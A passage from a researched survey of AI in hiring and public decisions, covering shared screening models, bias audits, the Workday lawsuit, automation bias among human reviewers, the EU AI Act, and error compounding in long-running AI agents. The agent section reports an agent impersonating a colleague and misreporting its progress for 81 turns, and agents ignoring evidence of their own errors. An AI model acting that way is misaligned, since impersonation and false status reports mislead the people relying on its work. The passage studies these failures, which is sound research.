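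Across the whole market, applicants who got jobs appeared to do better under a shared model. When Kim and colleagues limited each firm to one hire, the strongest applicants received several offers and could choose the firm they preferred. A shared model also reduced the advantage of people with time to send many applications. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made a person about seven times as likely to find a job when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when all firms used the same model.

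Employers had to balance the accuracy of their models against the diversity of those models. They hired the best people when each used a different company's newest model, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models. They did worst when all used the same randomly chosen model. Much of the harm from shared errors therefore falls on rejected applicants, while employers have good reason to keep choosing the most accurate models, which are also the most similar.

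### What audits of language models find

Auditors usually test a model by giving it the same CV with different names, and the results are mixed. In 2025 An, Huang and colleagues had five widely used models score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. The models scored women higher than equally qualified men, but scored Black men lower than other candidates. The researchers estimated that these differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points. Even the upper figure is less than half the gap at the first gate in Arbuzov's six-gate example.

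Small details of the setup can change whether a model shows bias. Karvonen and Marks, also in 2025, found that a simple instruction not to discriminate removed the bias in basic tests. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12%, with the models favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. An employer therefore can't rely on an audit of the same model under different instructions.

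Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) are much more pessimistic. In their commentary, *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, they argue that models exaggerate human prejudice, that training them to give acceptable answers hides the bias without removing it, and that many biases have grown in later models. In one study they cite, several models matched speakers of African American English with lower-status jobs than speakers of standard English who said the same things. A test that changes only the name on a CV would miss this bias.

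The commentary gives no effect sizes, and the audits that favoured women or Black candidates fit poorly with its claim that models simply enlarge existing prejudices. Lehr owns shares in a company that works to remove bias from machine learning, though the commentary says the company should not profit from it. Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which biased hiring decisions become training data for the next model. Each step is plausible, but worse results in newer models do not prove that this loop caused them.

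Some biases have no human counterpart. Xu, Li and Jiang reported in 2025 that models preferred CVs they had written. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their CVs with the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. Simple changes reduced the bias by more than half. An audit by race and sex would not test for this bias, and applicants can exploit it once they know which model an employer uses.

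Models can also develop biases about invented groups. Wu, Liu and colleagues had models repeatedly assign members of such groups to jobs and told them how each assignment turned out. All the groups were equally able, but the models came to reserve certain jobs for certain groups, and did so more than human participants. This bias was stronger in newer and larger models. Early luck mattered as it did in the policing urn, because a group that did well in its first jobs got more of them and the model learned little about the other groups. Removing human prejudice from the training data would not prevent this. The risk is mainly for systems that learn from their own placements, and is lower for a model that scores each CV separately.

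### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known legal test of shared hiring software in the United States is a lawsuit against Workday, whose products many large employers use to handle applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued in 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system, that every employer turned him down, and that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers control their own hiring decisions.

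The court's main rulings so far concern who can be sued and who can join the case:

- In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers if, as Mobley alleges, they had delegated part of the screening to it. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination.
- In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, open to applicants aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since September 2020. Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period.

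The court did not find in either ruling that the software discriminates. In the second, it decided only that the applicants' claims were similar enough to go forward together, and Workday can ask it to reconsider that once there is more evidence.

Mobley's own rejections cannot settle the question. If 100 employers each independently turned down 95% of applicants, about one applicant in 170 would be rejected by all of them. If each turned down 98%, about one in eight would. The scores the same software gave similar applicants of different ages would be more useful evidence, but outsiders cannot see them. If the claim proves correct, suing the supplier could correct one error at many employers at once, whereas separate suits against 100 employers would each reveal only part of it.

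### Is a consistent model better than recruiters?

Defenders of automated screening point out that recruiters are biased too. In a field experiment published in 2022, the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Employers were 2.1 percentage points less likely to contact applicants with distinctively Black names than those with distinctively white names. That gap is similar to the one to three points in the audit by An and colleagues, though the two studies measured different outcomes. This evidence doesn't clearly show whether a language model is more or less fair than the people it would replace.

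A model is easier to test than a human recruiter, because an auditor can give it the same CV a thousand times with different names. A supplier can also correct a fault for all its customers in one update. But Marin-Llobet and colleagues note that outside researchers have done nearly all the work on bias without access to training data or to how companies set the models up. Kim and colleagues add that New York City requires employers to audit hiring algorithms, yet few studies have examined what happens when several firms share one.

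A model's bias is best compared with the bias that recruiters share. In Arbuzov's simulation of three interviewers, adding a shared bias half the typical size of their individual biases raised the group's share of jobs from about 37% to 48%. A model could therefore be less biased than almost any single recruiter and still distort the whole market more than recruiters do together. However, the field experiment suggests that recruiters' biases don't cancel out completely, so a model with a smaller bias than the one they share would be an improvement for the group as a whole. It could still leave some qualified people with no employer willing to interview them. Employers could reduce that risk by having people read a random sample of the applications the model rejects, without seeing its scores first.

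## Human review: what experiments show about people who check AI advice

Institutions usually respond to fears about automated decisions by giving a person the final say. In one survey, 80% of organisations that use AI in hiring said they don't reject applicants without human review, according to University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Review can stop an error from spreading only if the reviewer notices it and overrules the system. In experiments, people who see a machine's advice often fail to do this, though they do much better under some conditions than others.

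### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubts. Researchers described it first in aviation and later in medicine. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. A doctor who misses sepsis because no alert appeared makes an error of omission.

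*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest measurement of the effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
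|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If these rates held across the 40 mammograms, the least experienced radiologists rated about 62% correctly and the most experienced about 71%. The suggestions were right 70% of the time, so the least experienced radiologists would have done better by copying every suggestion, and the most experienced did only about one percentage point better than the suggestions. A real product might be wrong less often, and the experiment can't establish whether radiologists would find rarer errors easier or harder to catch.

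Training doesn't fully protect people from bad AI advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Physicians given advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given error-free advice.

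These results also weaken the case for human review as a second opinion, because reviewers who start from the machine's answer tend to repeat its errors. Reviewers who work without that answer make errors that are partly different from the machine's.

### Choosing candidates with a biased assistant

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people would correct racial bias in AI hiring advice. They recruited 528 people online in the United States and gave each a job description and five CVs. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, two of them white men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth lacked the qualifications and was included to hide the study's purpose and catch inattentive participants. Names and membership of student and ethnic associations signalled race.

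Participants had four minutes to pick three candidates for interview, so anyone who avoided the unqualified one had to pick two candidates of one race and one of the other. They did this four times, first without AI and then, in random order, with balanced, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations. The researchers simulated the AI. They based the moderate bias on the preferences of three real language models, or on the reverse of those preferences. In the severely biased condition, the AI recommended candidates of only one race. The 16 occupations ranged from housekeeper to computer systems analyst.

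| AI recommendations | Chose a white majority, high-status jobs | Chose a white majority, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately pro-white (about 75% favoured white candidates) | 75% | 70% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately pro-non-white (about 25% favoured white candidates) | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

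*AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, Wilson and Caliskan's (2025) summary for the Brookings Institution, stresses that in high-status jobs, people's choices split evenly without AI but agreed with severely biased advice about 90% of the time. The results for moderately biased advice matter more in practice. In those cases, people's choices followed the AI's preferences so closely that the study found no significant difference between them. Participants resisted the AI's preferences slightly, and only when the bias was most extreme.

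Participants who thought poorly of the AI's advice could still be strongly influenced by it. Among those who called the recommendations poor, severe bias in favour of non-white candidates cut the chance of choosing mostly white candidates for a high-status job by about 45 percentage points. Among those who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias shifted choices by an average of 4 points when it matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49 points when it contradicted them. They may have recognised a familiar prejudice more easily than an unfamiliar one.

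Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates. The test measures how quickly a person links racial groups with high or low status, and employers already use similar tests in bias training. The University of Washington reports that taking the test first reduced bias by 13%, but Wilson and colleagues describe this as a trend. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect that depended on the job's status, though none of the individual comparisons was significant. Participants' test scores did not predict their choices, so another reminder about stereotypes might work as well.

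The four main candidates were equally qualified, so the experiment doesn't show that participants would have rejected a clearly better candidate on the AI's advice. The participants were also not professional recruiters, and the researchers discarded the 15% of trials in which they picked the unqualified candidate. Still, choices between similarly qualified candidates are common in hiring, and a bias that affects only those choices can add up over several rounds. A recruiter who checks one vacancy at a time may miss a moderate bias, because each recommendation can seem reasonable and the pattern shows only across hundreds of vacancies.

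### How a model can pass its bias to its users

The recruiters in that experiment might have gone back to even-handed choices once they stopped using the AI. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) examined whether working with a biased model also changes the judgments people make on their own.

Researchers showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. The researchers then trained an image-recognition model on the 5,000 answers. On each trial of the next stage, 50 new participants gave their own answer, saw the model's and could change their mind.

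| Who judged | Sets called "more sad" (correct figure: 50%) |
|---|---|
| Original participants | 53.1% |
| Model trained on their answers | 65.3% |
| New participants before working with the model | 49.9% |
| New participants working with the model, on average | 56.3% |
| The same participants in the last 50 of 300 trials | 61.4% |

The last two figures count the answers people gave before they saw the model's answer for that set, so participants had learned to see the faces as sadder rather than simply copying the model. When Glickman and Sharot replaced the model with people who had studied the original answers, the bias did not grow. Participants changed their minds in 33% of disagreements with the model but in only 11% of disagreements with another person. Part of the model's influence came from being labeled as an AI, because participants who thought it was a person reached 55.3% in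 the last trials, compared with 61.4% for those who were told it was an AI.

The model enlarged the bias because its training data were noisy, with only 63% of the original answers correct. When Glickman and Sharot took correct answers and switched 3% of them towards "sad", a model trained on these had a bias of only 3 percentage points. They then trained a model on random answers, 53% of which were "sad", and it called every set sad. If the answers contain no information about the faces, a model is most accurate if it always gives the more common answer, however small its majority. An agency that trains a model on its staff's past decisions runs a similar risk if those decisions are inconsistent and lean slightly one way.

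Accurate advice had the opposite effect. In a separate task, 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. After they worked with an algorithm that was always correct, their own average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overstated the figure by 25 points raised their average bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points. In follow-up studies, people worked with only one algorithm for longer. The accurate one reduced their error by 3.6 points, and the biased one produced a bias of 5.0 points. People took on at most about a fifth of the algorithm's bias, but they underestimated its influence.

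The effect also appeared with a commercial system. The image generator Stable Diffusion produced white men 85% of the time when asked for pictures of a financial manager. After participants saw some of these pictures, the share of their choices that picked a white man as the probable financial manager from a row of six faces rose from 32% to 38%. There was no such increase in a control group that saw abstract patterns.

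Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, but they didn't train a second model on the new participants' judgments, so their experiments can't show whether the bias would keep growing. They also don't know how long the effect lasts. The original participants' bias mostly faded with practice, from 56.7% "sad" answers in the first block of trials to 51.9% in the rest, which suggests that bias picked up from the model might also fade once people stop using it.

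### Better predictions in the hands of biased officials

Even an unbiased AI model can make discrimination worse if the person using it is biased. Khan (2023) argues this using a mathematical model of lending in *Can Unbiased Predictive AI Amplify Bias?*, a working paper from Queen's University in Canada.

A loan officer sees a prediction of each applicant's risk of default, adds a penalty if the applicant belongs to a minority, and rejects anyone whose total exceeds a cut-off. The prediction is right on average but contains random error. With a cut-off of 50% and a penalty of 10 percentage points, a minority applicant needs a predicted risk of 40% or less. The table shows the chances of approval when the random error has a standard deviation of 20 points and when better software cuts it to 5.

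| True risk of default | Imprecise software: white / minority | Gap | Precise software: white / minority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 84% / 69% | 15 points | 100% / 98% | 2 points |
| 45% | 60% / 40% | 20 points | 84% / 16% | 68 points |
| 60% | 31% / 16% | 15 points | 2% / 0% | 2 points |

The minority applicant with a true risk of 45% qualifies for the loan by the bank's own standard. Imprecise software sometimes underestimates the risk enough that even the prejudiced officer approves the loan, which Khan calls being "saved by randomness". Precise software rarely underestimates it by that much, so the applicant's chance of approval falls from 40% to 16%. Khan proves that greater precision can never narrow the gap for applicants whose true risk lies between the two groups' cut-offs.

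For applicants further from the cut-offs, the gap usually shrinks, because more precise software leaves less doubt about whether they qualify. Total discrimination can therefore rise or fall. If applicants' risks follow a bell curve centred on 50% with a standard deviation of about 17 points, the better software raises the overall gap in approval rates from 15 to 22 points. If the bank instead sets the cut-off for white applicants at 25%, the better software lowers the gap from 8 to 5 points.

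The paper is theoretical and assumes that the officer's prejudice stays the same when the software improves. Khan limits the argument to the short run because an officer who came to trust the precise predictions might stop adding a penalty. The argument still poses a problem for policies that rely on human review. If discrimination rises after an agency installs unbiased software, retraining the software would not help, and the remedy may be to give officials less discretion.

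### When people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

The result depended on who was better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, the team beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, and when the AI outperformed people, the team fell short of the AI by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

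| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. People who could barely tell fake reviews from real ones also couldn't tell which of the AI's answers to reject. Human review therefore works worst when an institution adopts AI because it is more accurate than the staff who check it.

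Most of these experiments used older systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, covering 420 papers and using AI agents for most of the searching and reading. Again, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. Teams in which people and AI handled different parts of the task tended to do better, but other differences between the experiments could explain that.

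Improving average accuracy is also only one reason to keep a person involved. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy might still be worthwhile if they catch the mistakes that would make someone lose their home.

### What makes review work

Reviewers catch more errors when they have evidence that did not come from the AI. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a trial in which general cardiologists judged that 6.5% of responses from the language model AMIE contained clinically significant false statements. The cardiologists usually identified these errors when they supervised AMIE, and working together produced fewer errors overall. Some of the false statements were easy to check against the records, such as a heart abnormality that the scan report didn't mention. The people choosing among equally qualified candidates had no comparable evidence to check the AI's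 advice against.

Institutions often ask reviewers to record their own view before they see the AI's. This prevents simple copying, but Glickman and Sharot's participants recorded their own view first on every trial and still picked up the AI's bias. Reviewers may also need to handle some cases without AI, which would let the institution compare their judgments with and without it.

Time matters because checking takes effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations from the AI don't reliably help and can increase trust in wrong advice. Checking also takes skill, as HMRC found when its temporary staff could not do the payroll check. The evidence on time is indirect, however. The CV experiment gave people about a minute per qualified candidate, to match real recruiters, but did not test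 whether more time would have helped them resist the bias.

Explanations help in some studies and not in others, and differences in feedback may be the reason. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The typical experiment had a single session of 30 cases, with no practice or feedback. When participants received explanations but no feedback, teams performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the human or AI alone, whichever was better. When they received both, teams performed 0.30 standard deviations better, although the uncertainty range for that estimate includes zero. None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies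 could explain the result.

Institutions often can't give reviewers that feedback because of the selective labels problem. One substitute is to mix cases with known answers into the reviewers' ordinary work and tell them afterwards which errors they missed. This would also give the institution an error rate for its reviewers, which few institutions have.

Warnings about particular cases can direct a reviewer's attention. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with advice from ChatGPT, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw a traffic-light rating for each piece of advice and ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The ratings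 came from three other language models, so the method may work less well on errors that models share than on planted ones.

A reviewer who spots an error must also be free to act on it. *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures* (Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) cites a European Commission study in which human overseers gave correct oversight only about half the time, mainly because they put their organisation's goals ahead of principles for responsible AI. Authority over single cases may not be enough, since Robodebt continued despite the tribunal's rulings.

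### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act addresses several of these concerns. It imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those used for recruitment and candidate filtering (*BiasLab*, 2026) and for deciding who is entitled to public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

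Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after they enter use to eliminate the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. The wording fits a hiring model that updates itself from its own shortlists. It may not cover a fixed model that the supplier replaces each year with a version trained on the previous year's decisions, although the same feedback loop could develop more slowly.

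The provisions on authority and on reversing an output match what the experiments suggest. Awareness is a weaker safeguard, since trained physicians and people who distrusted the AI still followed bad advice. Article 14 requires effective oversight but doesn't specify what share of errors reviewers must catch.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

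### Does a duty to review do more harm than good?

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. For example, EU data protection law restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", and Canada requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system.

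Green objects that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms, while most research suggests they can't do so reliably. Requiring human review gives agencies a reason to adopt a faulty system, because a reviewer will supposedly catch its mistakes. It also gives them someone to blame when the reviewer doesn't. HMRC's child benefit checks illustrate the concern. HMRC could say that its decisions were not automated, but the staff who suspended the payments did not catch the errors.

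Green proposes that before using an algorithm, a government agency should justify using one at all, and show with evidence that its staff can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. The agency would publish this case and could use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

Later research gives some reason to be less pessimistic about reviewers. Berger and colleagues argue that experiments have underestimated people by giving them no chance to learn when the AI is wrong, and the cardiology trial shows that specialists with the records in front of them can catch most errors. Wilson and colleagues, whose participants followed the AI very closely, still want people to stay in the process because they can adapt to unusual cases, take responsibility and make moral judgments. Because results vary so much with the task and the conditions, these findings support Green's demand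 that agencies test their reviewers, but they don't justify a rule that merely requires a human signature.

Green's alternative also has weaknesses. Approval protects people only if the approving body knows what it is approving, and those who approved Robodebt and HMRC's checks did not. Public scrutiny might have exposed the legal problem in the Robodebt plan, but it could have caught the change HMRC made after its pilot only if HMRC had disclosed it.

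## AI agents: errors over long tasks and across teams

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, often using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The reviewers in the previous section judged one recommendation at a time. An agent builds each step on its own earlier output, often with nobody checking in between, so an early mistake can affect every later step. In a team of agents, one agent can also build on another's mistake.

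### Twenty edits to the same document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, April 2026), a Microsoft Research study, measured how well language models preserve documents that people ask them to edit. Its test, DELEGATE-52, contains 310 sets of real documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

Judging an edited document normally takes an expert. Laban and his co-authors avoided the need for one by pairing every edit with its reversal. In one accounting task, the model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, with no memory of the first, it receives the files and an instruction to merge them in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original ledger. Each model made ten such round trips, or 20 interactions, always starting from the document it had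 last produced.

The score measures how similar the final document is to the original. The researchers wrote a separate scoring program for each field, so that only changes in meaning count. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, but rewriting it as 0.2 kg doesn't. The table shows six of the 19 models. The last column shows what each model would have kept if every round trip had removed the same percentage as the first.

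| Model | Kept after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | After 20 at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 39% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 41% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | less than 1% |

The best three models lost an average of 25%, and the average loss across all 19 was about half. The researchers called a model ready for a field if it kept at least 98% after 20 interactions. Python programming was the only field in which most models met this standard, and Gemini 3.1 Pro met it in 11 of the 52 fields. Models did better on highly structured or repetitive files, such as databases and chess records, than on recipes, fiction or earnings statements. Splitting, merging and categorizing material caused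 more damage than small local changes.

The researchers also varied the working conditions. The figures below are for GPT 5.4. Document lengths are in tokens, the pieces of text that models process. 1,000 tokens is roughly 750 English words.

| Conditions | Kept after 2 interactions | After 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| With tools for handling files and running code | 89.2% | 68.3% |
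| Without irrelevant files | 94.7% | 77.8% |
| Documents of 1,000 tokens (separate experiment) | 97.3% | 91.4% |
| Documents of 10,000 tokens (separate experiment) | 90.1% | 59.9% |

Irrelevant files made almost no difference at first but lowered scores by more than six points by the end, so a short test would have missed most of their effect. All four models tested with tools scored worse with them, by about six points on average. Laban told VentureBeat that the models could not write reliable programs on the spot for so many kinds of file, and rewrote whole documents instead. He recommends tools built for one format, such as a function that moves entries within a ledger.

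### A few severe errors instead of many small ones

Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 80.9% of the content, more than the 72% it would have kept if errors had compounded at a constant rate. It lost 13.4 points in the first ten interactions and 5.7 in the last ten. The other models' losses also slowed. In an extended test of 100 interactions, GPT 5.4 fell below 60% and was still losing content at the end, but much more slowly than at the start.

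One possible reason is that each set of documents came with only five to ten edits, so later round trips repeated earlier ones. Another is that some documents are much harder than others. Suppose a quarter of the documents lose 12.8% of their remaining content on every round trip and the rest lose nothing. On average, 96.8% of the content remains after one round trip, the same as for Gemini. After ten, 81.4% remains, close to Gemini's 80.9%. The average loss slows because the hard documents have less left to lose, even though each document's rate of loss stays the same.

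Individual runs also lost points much less smoothly than the averages. Laban and colleagues counted a critical failure whenever a single round trip lowered the score by at least ten points. Only 38% of Gemini's runs had one within 20 interactions, but these failures caused 86% of its total loss. Across all models, the share ranged from 81% to 97%. If Gemini's 86% applies to its average loss of 19.1 points, critical failures removed about 43 points from each run that had one, while smaller errors together removed an average of less than 3 points per run.

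Most of this damage therefore came from severe failures, not from the gradual build-up of small errors that the word "compounding" suggests. A longer task was riskier mainly because each extra step was another chance of a severe failure, and later steps then worked from the damaged document. An office checking the work should treat a few clean steps at the beginning as weak evidence about the rest. For example, GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two interactions but were 16 points apart after 20.

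The damage is also easy to overlook. Weaker models mostly deleted material, while the leading models mostly kept it but introduced errors. A reader may notice a missing page but probably won't notice an altered figure in a table that looks complete, and the experiments on human review suggest that people miss many errors of this kind.

DELEGATE-52 is a stress test. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* emphasizes that nobody checked the documents between steps, that the tools were basic, and that commercial systems can reduce the losses by adding checks. The score also doesn't measure whether users would be satisfied with the edits. Newer models have superseded all of those in the table, and progress was fast even among those tested. GPT 4o kept 14.7% and GPT 5.4 kept 71.5%, and the two are 16 months apart. Laban expects models to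 reach near-perfect scores soon if that continues. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what a current model would lose. The finding that short tests underestimate long-run damage may still apply to newer models, since it held for both weak and strong models in the test.

### Does the failure rate change during a task?

In most tests of long tasks, evaluators record only whether the agent succeeded, and compare this with the time the task would take a skilled person. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent may have a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. The agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which its success rate falls to half. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and 80% of 19-minute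 tasks.

Ord drew on *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the evaluation group METR. METR found that models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks four to six times shorter than those on which they succeeded half the time. A constant failure rate implies a factor of only 3.1, so the agents were less reliable on short tasks than their half-lives would suggest. According to Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ord has since changed his mind and now thinks the failure rate falls as a task goes on.

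Zhao proves that curves of success against task length can't show whether an agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on. If an agent finds some tasks easy and others hard, the overall failure rate can appear to fall even if the rate is constant or rising within every task, as in the document example above. Running each task several times helps to distinguish a real fall from differences in difficulty between tasks, but only if the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one.

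In four experiments with two openly available models, Zhao doubled the number of steps requested and compared accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. Accuracy was lower in the longer version every time. The largest cause seemed to be the longer lists that the model had to read. The tasks were artificial, so the size of the effect may not carry over to office work. But the result undermines the usual way of estimating reliability, which is to measure the error rate on one step and multiply, assuming that the rate stays the same in longer tasks.

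*Beyond pass@1* (2026) found a similar pattern across 23,392 runs by ten models. Average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium ones and 50.5% on long ones. The study considers this decline faster than a fixed error rate per step would predict, and suggests that agents persist in their mistakes instead of recovering. As evidence, it cites a rise in one model's early failures, from 2% on short tasks to 11% on very long ones. But Zhao's results suggest another explanation, that longer tasks can be harder from the first step. The decline also did not keep accelerating, since success on very long tasks was 52.1%, slightly higher than on long ones.

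### Mistakes that agents had the evidence to correct

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the original error in 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. The typical error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the typical gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run.

In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the mistake. Returning the agents to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In many of the others, the fault lay in a plan that the agents would have followed again.

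In one example, an agent in a simulated software company needed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was stored. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

Wang and colleagues also found failures that the agents had not caused. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter crashed the agent in charge, and the surrounding software issued an ordinary-looking final answer that no agent had written. The researchers used a language model, Claude, to analyse the 95 runs, though a simple text search was enough to find these crashes. Because the study covers only failures, it can't show how often agents notice a mistake and recover.

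Dividing work among agents can make recovery harder. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) compared single agents that search the web with teams in which a coordinator assigns the searching to other agents. When a website refused access, single agents still answered about 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 52% to 54% for the teams. A single agent sees the refusal and can try another source, but a team's coordinator receives only a finished reply and may never learn that a source was missing. Teams also met more refusals, so part of the gap may come from harder searches. HMRC's child benefit data had a similar omission, because the list of apparent emigrants that staff received did not show who had missed a flight.

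### Bias along a chain of models

Passing a judgment from one model to another can also make it more extreme. In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, Li, Gao and Wang (2026) gave models 70 situations, such as a visa application or an organ transplant, each with three candidates of different ages, genders and races. The first model split 100% among the candidates to show whom it would prioritize, and explained its choice. Later models saw the earlier reasoning and gave their own percentages.

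The researchers treated an equal three-way split as unbiased and measured each answer's departure from it with the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. For example, a change from 60/20/20 to 70/20/10 raises the coefficient by half. The table gives the average coefficient relative to that of the first model's answer, for groups of models that passed their reasoning through four rounds.

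| Models in the group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini only | 1.69 | 2.01 | 1.98 | 2.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 only | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.18 | 1.20 |
| Both | 1.26 | 1.41 | 1.45 | 1.44 |

Mixing the two models gave a result between those of the separate groups, but the imbalance still grew. It also grew when the models were given different professions, such as doctor and lawyer. A model assigned to criticise the earlier reasoning sometimes reduced the imbalance, but it grew again at the next stage. Most of the increase came early. GPT-4o-mini's figure levelled off at about 2, whereas it would have passed 8 by the fourth round if the first increase had repeated in every round, assuming the scale allowed it.

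The Gini coefficient measures how strongly the models favour one candidate, whatever the reason, so a model that became more confident in a sensible choice would also count as more biased. The final choices of one four-model chain, which favoured younger people, women and Black people, are better evidence of demographic bias. But the instructions told the models to consider age, race and gender, and the models had little other information about the people they ranked. An employer's system with more information about each candidate and different instructions might behave differently.

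Li and colleagues also added a sentence to a visa case saying that young people often accomplish innovative achievements. The first model then strongly favoured the youngest candidate, and each later model strengthened the preference. The researchers call the sentence neutral, which is doubtful because it favours one candidate. Still, the case shows how a remark in a background document can influence a decision and then gain apparent support as several models repeat it.

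Li and colleagues attribute the growth to models' tendency to agree with what they read. Bosnjakovic (2026), in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, found that four developers' newer models were less inclined to defer to others' views than their older ones. Most of the models in the chains date from 2024 and early 2025, so the effect may be weaker today. Bosnjakovic also warns companies against relying on a mix of suppliers to solve the problem, because Li and colleagues found that bias still grew in one such mix. The hiring research also found that models from different suppliers share many errors.

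### Cheating that spreads between agents

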